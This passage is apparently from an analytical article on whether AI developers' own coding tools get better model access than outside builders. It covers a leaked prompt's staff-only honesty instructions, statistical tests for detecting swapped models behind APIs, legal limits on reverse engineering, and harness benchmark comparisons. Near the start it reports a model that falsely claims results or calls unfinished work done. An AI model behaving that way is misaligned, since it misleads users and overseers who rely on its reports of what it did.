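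The claim that staff received stricter instructions on honesty accurately describes the code. Vibehackers quotes the passage and gives its location. The passage told the model to report failed tests along with the output, to admit when it had not run a check, and never to describe unfinished work as done. Nearby staff-only lines told it to test its work before reporting success and to speak up if a request rested on a misconception. The public build had none of these instructions but did include one to be extra concise.

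A comment above the honesty passage explains that passage by citing a false-claims rate of 29–30% for "Capybara v8", compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Vibehackers concluded that Anthropic's model "fabricates results nearly a third of the time", but the comment does not support a claim that broad. It does not define a false claim or name the test, and a test designed to provoke false claims would produce a higher rate than ordinary work.

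It's also unclear who was using Capybara. Vibehackers and *Inside Claude Code* both treat it as a variant of Claude 4.6, which was available to customers. But Nolan reported that a leaked draft announcement used the name for an unreleased model larger than Opus, then the largest model Anthropic sold. If only staff could use Capybara v8, the instruction mostly corrected a fault that customers had not yet encountered. If customers were already using it, Anthropic was withholding a remedy for false reports from them.

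### Two readings of the same lines

The innocent explanation is that employees try out changes before customers get them. Several staff-only passages include a note to revisit or remove them when a new model launches. Mehta quotes another comment with an instruction to open a feature up "once validated on external via A/B", meaning after a trial comparing groups of outside users with and without it.

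The history of the length limit supports this reading. In the leaked code, only staff had an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. On 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing, Anthropic gave an almost identical instruction to everyone. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction had probably made employees' tool slightly worse for weeks. Anthropic also has a fair reason not to rush out the honesty instruction, because a sentence that looks harmless can affect quality in ways that initial tests miss.

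On the critical reading, Anthropic knew that its model sometimes reported success falsely, wrote a few sentences to reduce this, and gave them only to its own engineers. Vibehackers calls the public version "deliberately dumbed-down". The notes about later release make "deliberately" hard to support, but the complaint has some force, because a false report that the tests passed can do a customer real damage, and Anthropic could have told customers about the problem while it was testing the fix.

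The leak can't settle this because it is a snapshot, which doesn't show how long staff had had the instruction or whether customers got it later. Later public packages could help, since any instruction the program itself gives the model has to be somewhere in its text or its requests. If the honesty passage appeared there within a few months, it was a staged test, but if it was still missing a year later, it would be hard to call it an experiment.

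By then the passage would matter less as a difference in access, because any customer can copy the published wording into their own project's instructions. Before the leak, customers could have written something similar, but they could not have known that Anthropic had found it necessary. They can't reproduce the staging server or the internal header this way, because both depend on Anthropic's servers. The code also reveals the least about these two items.

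A flag is weak evidence that anyone used a feature. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter d4rkp4ttern described code in Claude Code that clears old tool results after an hour's pause, but it was off by default and only a server-side flag could turn it on. Code comments can also be wrong. Ong and Vikati found two that disagreed about whether Anthropic hosts the connection to Datadog, a monitoring service. But some names of unreleased models turned out to be real. Mehta found references to Opus 4.7 about two weeks before Anthropic released it.

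An experiment may also harm customers. PC Format's *Anthropic potajemnie śledził część użytkowników Claude Code* (July 2026) reported the discovery of a hidden mechanism in Claude Code that identified some users who connected through Chinese proxy servers or had links to Chinese AI laboratories. Anthropic confirmed the mechanism existed, described it as an experiment to counter abuse and the copying of its models, and withdrew it.

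The separate staff build also harmed customers indirectly. In March and April, Anthropic was slow to find out why Claude Code had got worse, and its own testing did not at first reproduce the problems. InfoQ attributes this partly to staff using different builds from customers. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the exact public version. All three faults were in Anthropic's own products, so they did not affect outside developers using the API.

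The leak is less useful for comparing Claude Code with a rival tool than the excitement suggested, because most of the striking passages concern the employee build, which Anthropic does not sell. Mehta found that the prices in the code matched Anthropic's public rates exactly. This is only mild evidence against a hidden discount, because the program uses those prices to estimate costs and the server does the billing.

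### What the law allows

Watching a lawfully installed program run is usually legally safer than taking its code apart, and both are safer than redistributing a leaked copy. The rules differ between the United States and the European Union, and legislators wrote most of them long before products like Claude Code existed.

American law allows some inspection of software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court held that disassembling a program can be fair use if there is no other way to study its functional parts and there is a legitimate reason to study them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a trade secret. However, a contract can prohibit reverse engineering that these laws allow. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court enforced a licence that did so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms have both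 contained such a ban, except where the law does not permit one, though the current terms may differ.

Two other American statutes apply once an inspection involves a technical barrier or someone else's server. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Good-faith security researchers have some protection under both. The Library of Congress renewed a DMCA exemption for them in 2024, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge them under the CFAA.

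These protections are for people who look for security flaws. They do not obviously cover someone investigating whether a developer favours its own product, and they do not stop the developer from closing an account or suing for breach of contract. In 2024 the Library of Congress rejected a proposed DMCA exemption for research into bias and other harms in AI systems. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers had described came mainly from the companies' control over their services, which an exemption would not change.

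EU law protects observation more firmly. Under the Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe, study and test a program while running it in the ways their licence allows, and a contract cannot remove that right. Decompiling, or turning the shipped program back into readable code, is more restricted. The directive permits it where it is indispensable for making another program work with the first, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice also allowed it for correcting errors. A company that needs its tool to connect with Claude Code may therefore have a right to decompile it even where a journalist or auditor does not.

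The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive exempts people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but an undisclosed staff feature may not count as wrongdoing. EU law gives good-faith researchers no general immunity from computer crime law. Belgium introduced a national immunity in 2023 for people who report vulnerabilities and meet certain conditions.

Code that a company leaks by accident remains under copyright. Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, cites a report that Anthropic sent DMCA takedown notices against copies on GitHub. The developer Sigrid Jin responded by rewriting the code in Python, and the legal status of that version is uncertain. Aras was more careful, as were Ong and Vikati. They quoted short passages without redistributing the code. Those passages are enough to answer most questions about access, provided that a second analysis quotes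 the same lines.

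## Testing whether two channels serve the same model

Published pages and an application's code can't show which weights answered a request, so the matrix for GPT-5.5 listed "the same weights as in Codex" only as an inference. An outsider can check such an inference by sending the same prompts through both channels many times and comparing the answers. The repetition is necessary because models generate text partly at random, so even a single channel will often answer the same prompt differently.

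### The question in statistical form

For a given prompt x, channel P produces each possible answer y with probability P(y | x), and channel Q with probability Q(y | x). The null hypothesis is that these probabilities are equal for every prompt and answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formulated the problem this way, and most later work has done the same.

The tester samples answers from both channels and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the channels were identical. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the tester concludes that the channels differ. The threshold sets the false alarm rate, which is how often the test finds a difference between identical channels. Power is how often the test detects a real difference, and it depends on the size of the difference and the number of samples.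 If a test has low power, finding no difference is very weak evidence that the channels are the same.

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, yes or no. Channel A answers "yes" 120 times in 200 (60%) and channel B 92 times in 200 (46%). Together they answered "yes" 212 times in 400, or 53%. If both channels really had that rate, the gap between two samples of 200 would have a standard error of

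√(0.53 × 0.47 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.05

The observed gap of 0.14 is about 2.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.005). Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly once in 200 tries.

A p-value of 0.005 is good evidence of a difference if the tester tried only one prompt, but weaker evidence if it was the lowest of 20. With a 5% false alarm rate on each of 20 independent prompts, two identical channels would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of prompts, giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The result of 0.005 is above this threshold, so it is not significant. If the same proportions had come from 400 samples per channel, z would be about 4.0 and p below 0.0001, which would be significant even after the correction.

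It's best to work out the number of samples beforehand. If the true rates are 60% and 46%, 200 samples per channel have only about a 41% chance of passing the corrected threshold, while 400 have about 83%. Adding samples until the result becomes significant raises the false alarm rate. For continuous monitoring, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, a running measure of evidence that lets the tester stop at any time.

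### Comparing whole answers

Counting works for yes or no, but a tester may never see the same long answer twice. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how much the answers resemble one another. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a kernel, a rule for scoring the similarity of two answers. Their string kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

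k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

MMD(P, Q) = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If the channels are identical, an answer from P resembles one from Q as much as it resembles another from P, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose that pairs of answers match at 12 positions on average within P, 14 within Q and 10 between the two. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. To check whether chance could explain a value this large, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups, recalculate the MMD and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give 6 or more. Since a single test covers all the prompts, the tester doesn't need to correct for the number of prompts.

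In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against models quantized (stored with less precise numbers to save memory) or watermarked (altered so that the provider can recognise their text). It nearly always distinguished different models, but only about 75% of the time for closely related ones, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

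Later results have been less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a provider that secretly answers some requests with an 8-bit quantized copy of the model. When the copy wrote a fifth of the answers, the MMD test did hardly better than chance. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when the copy wrote every answer. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the copy's text from the original's, but these were right only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. When asked directly, the models usually gave the right family name but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a one-line system prompt could get them to name a different company.

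Testing is difficult partly because honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They may change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, penalise repetition, or add a short system prompt. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds high enough to tolerate such choices. With 200 requests, the MMD test then had zero power to detect a provider that substituted another model in 10% of its answers. Their own test calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still stand out. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints.

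API-TAIL is probably the best current choice for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the tester has to run the claimed model to calculate the probabilities. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also needs a local copy of the model, because it ranks one API answer per prompt among 100 answers from that copy. Ordinary outsiders can't use either test on GPT-6 or Claude because they can't run those models themselves.

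### Fingerprints from short answers

For closed-weight models, the most useful method of 2026 is similar to the yes/no example. Models asked to pick a number or a colour at random favour certain answers, which differ from model to model. This pattern can serve as a fingerprint, which *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines as a signature that distinguishes one model from others. Unlike a watermark, this fingerprint exists without anyone deliberately adding it.

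Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used five prompts of this kind, two in Chinese and three in English. They first put each prompt to a trusted endpoint 1,000 times and stored the counts. To test another endpoint, they asked it each question 50 times and compared the two sets of counts with a chi-squared test, which extends the yes/no calculation to more than two options. This gave five p-values, which they combined with the Cauchy combination test:

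T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p)) over the prompts

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

In this formula a p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one of 0.005 adds about 64. In the 20-prompt example, if one prompt gives 0.005 and the others all give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.10, which is not a detection. If five prompts give 0.005 and the rest give 0.5, it is 0.02, which is. Bonferroni would detect nothing in either case, because no single prompt gets below 0.0025.

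Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each model for each of the others. It distinguished nearly all of the 240 pairs, even within one developer's family. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

Stored fingerprints can also suggest which model is answering. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the best match among 15 candidates was correct 99.9% of the time. The method can estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute as well. When that share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 with 200. These simulations always included the true model among the candidates, which a real tester can't guarantee. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that a reseller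 charged the official GPT-5 price for an endpoint whose fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. This is strong evidence that the endpoint wasn't serving GPT-5, but weaker evidence that it was serving GLM-4-9B in particular.

Some simpler fingerprints are less reliable than they first appear. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to identify model families from the number of tokens an endpoint reports for a prompt. The method was perfect on the data used to develop it, but on fresh data it recognised only half of the related pairs it could assess. Matching counts show only that two endpoints split and wrap text in the same way, and different models can do that too. Anyone designing a fingerprint should fix its thresholds before testing it on new data.

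For agents like Codex, tool choices may be easier to compare than final text. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an agent picks each tool in a fixed set of situations. It also uses MMD, but with a kernel that equals 1 if two samples come from the same situation and show the same choice, and 0 otherwise. The tester has to offer both channels the same tools, or the comparison will mostly measure differences in the available tools.

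### Token probabilities and near-ties

Where an API returns log probabilities, testers can read a model's preferences directly instead of estimating them from counts. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is the single letter "x" and the answer a single token. The tester repeats the request about ten times per channel and averages the log probability of each token the API lists. The test statistic is the average absolute gap between the channels:

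S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(P) − āᵢ(Q)|

where āᵢ is the average for token i and n is the number of tokens. Random shuffling then gives a p-value, as with MMD. This test could detect a single step of additional training. At the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, running it every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

The drawback is that developers decide whether to provide the numbers. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned them. Cai and colleagues noted in March 2025 that Anthropic did not provide them, and OpenAI withholds them for GPT-6 Astra.

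A newer method gets nearly the same sensitivity from text alone. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero the model should always choose the more likely token, so even a tiny change in the weights can change which token it chooses. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They took 50 reference samples for each chosen prompt and compared them with three new ones at every check. When two tokens are tied, three new samples will be identical a quarter of the time by chance, so they averaged the results over five prompts.

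Researchers found border inputs, prompts for which a model's top choices of first token are nearly tied, on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method is very good at detecting changes in one channel over time, but less suited to comparing two channels, because small differences between their servers can also break a tie. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, since the tester could not see the first token.

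The table gives the main requirements of each method.

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests in the published set-up | Use on a closed-weight product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a string kernel (Gao and colleagues) | Text from both channels | About 250 per channel | Possible, if the prompts and settings match |
| Short-answer fingerprint (Miao and colleagues) | Text from both channels | 250, plus 5,000 once for the reference | Possible, with the same condition |
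| Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Log probabilities from both channels | About 10 per channel | Only if the developer exposes them |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Very low temperature and a visible first token | 15 per check, plus 250 once for the reference | Rarely |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | The model's weights | 200 | Not for outsiders |

### Why a product is harder to test

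These studies mostly compared one API with another, where the tester writes the whole prompt and can usually choose the settings. A first-party product adds its own text to the prompt. Miao and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by changing the prompt or settings but not the model. Under the larger changes, such as adding a persona or a long neutral passage before the question, their test flagged GPT-6 Sol every time. It passed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69% of the time under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, but flagged it every time under most of the larger ones. Mei and colleagues found a similar result with a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged the provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

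If someone asks the five fingerprint questions in Codex and through the bare API and gets different answers, they have learned almost nothing about the weights, because the instructions that Codex sends would probably be enough to cause the difference.

A better experiment is to run the same copy of Codex with each of its two logins, so that both endpoints receive identical instructions and tools. The server's system message is still hidden and could differ between the endpoints. If the answers match, the weights are probably the same and the system message probably makes little difference on those prompts. A mismatch could have several causes, including a difference in the system message.

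The tests assume that each answer is independent of the others, which is untrue if the product remembers earlier conversations. The tester should therefore turn memory off and start a new session for every question. The tester should also alternate between the channels, so that a busy hour on the servers affects both equally.

Some products also use a router, which assigns each request to a model, perhaps a small one for easy questions and a large one for hard ones. Short questions about colours could then all go to the small model and reveal nothing about the one that writes code. Fingerprinting such a product requires prompts that resemble the work in question, even though the answers take longer to produce and are harder to compare.

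Products also offer less control over randomness. An API may let the tester set the temperature, and a few let them fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. Chat windows usually offer neither option. Subscription limits also slow testing. The Plus plan reportedly allowed 15 to 80 GPT-5.5 messages per five hours in April 2026, so a 250-request test would have taken between 15 hours and more than three days, and the developer could have changed the model in that time.

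Two extra runs make the results much easier to interpret. The first compares a channel with itself on different days. If the test finds a difference, its false alarm rate is higher than the threshold implies. The second compares the API with and without a short added system prompt. If the gap between the product and the API is no larger than the gap the added prompt produces, there is little reason to suspect different weights.

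### What can cause a difference

Identical weights can produce different answers even with the same prompt and settings. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model does billions of such sums, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different outputs.

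Number formats have a larger effect. A provider can store weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes the model cheaper to serve but its calculations less precise. Whether an 8-bit copy is "the same model" is partly a matter of definition. Gao and colleagues accepted an endpoint if it matched the original at either 32 or 16 bits, and Mei and colleagues also accepted some lower-precision versions. When testing for a difference in access, I would be stricter and count lower precision as a difference. If a developer serves 16-bit weights in its own product and 4-bit weights in the API, outside builders have something different, but the test alone cannot show whether it is noticeably worse.

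Faults can also cause unintended differences between two channels. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A test during those weeks could have found a real difference between an affected channel and an unaffected one. After detecting a difference, it is sensible to repeat the test a few days later and ask the developer about it, though the answer may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

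### What a pass leaves open

A pass means the test found no difference large enough for it to detect on the prompts it used. With 20 yes/no prompts and 200 samples per channel, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 19 percentage points. Two channels that differ by 10 points on only one prompt would usually pass. A report of a pass should therefore include the smallest difference the test would probably have detected.

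Rare substitution is also easy to miss. If a channel sends 1% of its requests to another model, a 250-request test will include only two or three substituted answers. Substitution is even harder to detect when the two models are very closely related. On long answers, API-TAIL almost never detected one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, even when the older model produced a quarter of the answers.

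Passing the test also doesn't show that the channels match on prompts nobody tried. Two channels might agree on colours and Wikipedia passages and differ only on topics such as computer security. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send them to the right model. This is more of a worry with a dishonest reseller than with a developer's own API. Fixed public prompts make it easy, and writing new ones takes little effort.

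### Proof with the developer's help

Attestation avoids most of these problems, but only the developer can provide it. The practical version uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's operator. The hardware computes and signs a hash of the software and weights loaded there. The hash is a short code that changes if any part of the software or weights changes. A user can then check the signature and compare the hash with one the developer has published.

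A developer could show that two channels use the same weights, without revealing the weights, by publishing signed hashes of them from both channels. Matching hashes would establish this only for the machines that produced them. Separate hashes of the server's system message could show whether the channels share that too. The attestation would also have to cover the router, because otherwise the developer could attest one machine and send the requests to another.

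The slowdown appears manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. Users would still have to trust the chip maker, and someone outside the company would need to inspect the software, since a hash proves little if nobody outside knows what the code does.

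Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove mathematically that it ran a particular model, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust the hardware. They are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a more efficient test for a checker who has a trusted copy of the model. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker share the random seed, they add the same noise and should choose the same token. In the experiments, their tokens matched more than 98% of the time, and rounding errors caused the remaining mismatches. The checker measures how far each mismatched token's total fell below the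 expected token's total and averages this over many tokens. The method almost perfectly distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original within 300 tokens.

An outside builder could not do this with a closed-weight model, but an evaluator with access to the weights could. OpenAI has promised checkpoints to some organisations. If one of them could also run the checkpoints and get the seeds for a random sample of requests from Codex and the public API, it could check both channels against the same weights without publishing anything about the model.

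## Measuring how much the difference is worth

Two channels can give measurably different answers that are equally useful. To find out whether a developer's product does better work because of an access difference, a tester has to give that product and an outside tool the same tasks and count the successes. Working out why one did better takes more effort than counting them.

### A six-point lead

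Suppose a tester gives 500 programming tasks to Codex, signed in with a ChatGPT account, and to an outside coding tool that uses OpenAI's public API. Both are set to the same model name. Codex solves 310 tasks (62%) and the outside tool solves 280 (56%).

If the two tools had worked on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.59 × 0.41 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.031

The gap of 0.06 is then about 1.9 standard errors, with p just above 0.05. But both tools attempted the same tasks, and this calculation ignores that. The full results might look like this:

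| | Outside tool solved it | Outside tool failed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex solved it | 230 | 80 |
| Codex failed | 50 | 140 |

The 370 tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to decide which tool is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 130. If the tools were equally good, each should win about half of them. With b = 80 and c = 50, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 130 ≈ 6.9

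and p is about 0.009. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from roughly 1.6 to 10.4 points. Pairing helps here because the same tasks tend to be hard for both tools. If their successes had been unrelated, about 243 tasks would have split them, and the paired test would have been no more sensitive than the first calculation.

Even so, a statistically significant result from one run is weak evidence. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested one model twice in three harnesses on 445 of these tasks. In the first run, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, one trailed another by a significant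 3.4 points, but the gap was no longer significant when they combined the runs.

Liu and Han recommend rerunning each combination of model and harness with nothing changed and reporting the result next to any difference between harnesses. On their 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

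### Separating the harness from the channel

The six-point lead in the example is probably real, but it doesn't show whether the model, the settings or the harness caused it, because Codex and the outside tool differ in both harness and channel. A crossed design runs each harness on each channel:

| | ChatGPT login | API key |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | a = 310 | b |
| Outside tool | c | d = 280 |

Three quantities then describe the result:

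harness effect = ((a − c) + (b − d)) / 2

channel effect = ((a − b) + (c − d)) / 2

fit = (a − b) − (c − d)

The harness and channel effects always add up to a − d, the original lead of 30 tasks. The fit is the extra benefit that Codex gets from the ChatGPT channel compared with the outside tool. The two missing numbers can change the explanation completely:

| b | c | Harness effect | Channel effect | Fit | Likely explanation |
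|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 306 | 284 | 26 | 4 | 0 | Codex is a better harness |
| 284 | 306 | 4 | 26 | 0 | The ChatGPT channel has a better model or better settings |
| 282 | 281 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 27 | Codex does better only on the ChatGPT channel |

In the last case the two averages are misleading, because neither the harness nor the channel helps much alone. A channel effect may also come from the model, its settings, or both. If an equality test suggests that the weights match, the tester can vary the visible settings one at a time, but a hidden system message will remain a possible cause.

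A tester can fill all four cells only if the terms permit it. For Claude, the equivalent of c may be missing, since Anthropic blocked OpenClaw from using Claude subscriptions. Without it, the tester can still compare Claude Code on both channels, and Claude Code with OpenClaw on the API, but can't calculate the fit.

### Equal budgets, time and tools

An agent with a larger budget will often solve more tasks. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* found that developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models were 2–4% above the best open-source results. Its explanations for the gap include choosing among several candidate answers and using more computing power, both of which depend partly on budget.

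One way to include cost is to divide total spending, including on failed tasks, by the number of tasks solved. If each tool in the example spent $500, Codex would cost $1.61 per solved task and the outside tool $1.79. Real differences can be much larger. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three outside harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

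Scores also depend on time and hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing power and memory available to each task. The score was 6 points higher in the most generous setup than in the strictest. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, used the same method to set resources for version 4.0 and now allows eight hours per task, so the strongest models rarely run out of time.

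Equal tools should mean the same installed programs and network access. Liu and Han cut off the agent's internet access after finding that it had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The harness's tools for editing and searching files are part of the product, so a first comparison should leave them unchanged. Reasoning effort is harder to equalise. Epoch AI warns in *Terminal-Bench* that some coding tools set or adjust it in ways an evaluator can't correct.

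### What comparisons have found

Members of the Terminal-Bench team have run several models both in the developer's harness and in their own neutral one, Terminus 2. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard gives these scores, each with a margin of error of 2 to 3 points:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | 2.7 |
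| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's harnesses lead every time, but Google's does not. The consistent lead of the first two is more persuasive than any one of these gaps. The size of the lead also varies a lot between models from the same developer. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives GPT-5.4 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2, a much larger gap than for GPT-5.5.

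Faulty tasks can change which harness scores higher. On version 2.0 of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in Terminus 2. After the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, it scored 70.1% in Claude Code and 63.8% in Terminus 2.

The most striking result came in December 2025 from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark team's harness and 78% in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1, however, scored almost 10 points higher in the team's harness than in Claude Code. The team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that the team's own detailed instructions, written for weaker models, were limiting the newer one.

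Other testers found no clear advantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with METR's general-purpose harnesses by the length of task a model could complete with each. Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. However, METR tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, and both products worked without a human to consult, although people mostly use them interactively.

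Liu and Han's study is the best controlled. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of three runs, and the two outside harnesses solved 37 and 38. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the difference was not significant after correction. The smallest gap that a study of 445 tasks can reliably detect is about 5 points, so a smaller advantage remains possible.

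A developer's own harness often seems to add a few points or nothing measurable, with some large exceptions. A lead over one outside harness can also come from faults in that harness. LangChain's *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* describes how the company, which makes tools for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model. A fair test therefore compares a first-party product with the best outside harness available. These studies were designed to compare harnesses, not channels, so they don't show how much a non-public endpoint helps.

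### Keeping the model's reasoning

The largest recent difference came from settings that outside builders could already use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

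ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now tests models both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores on unpublished games of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the score rose from 62.7% with the Standard harness to 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, and the cost fell from $26,098 to $17,332. At low effort, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%.

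Mozilla.ai, which is building a competing tool for managing models, sees these results as evidence of lock-in. Its article *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* points out that a builder can't move the encrypted reasoning to another company's model. This makes switching harder, but it doesn't give Codex better access than an outside tool that stays with OpenAI. Both settings are in the public API, and OpenAI recommends them to builders. The article also attributes higher scores to closed, proprietary harnesses. That explanation fits this case poorly because OpenAI ran the test through its public API.

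Outsiders may not need the developer's method. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness that reached that score with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. But the team probably used the public games, and according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize does not accept scores on those games as a measure of progress because builders can tune their systems to the games.

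### Models trained on the developer's tools

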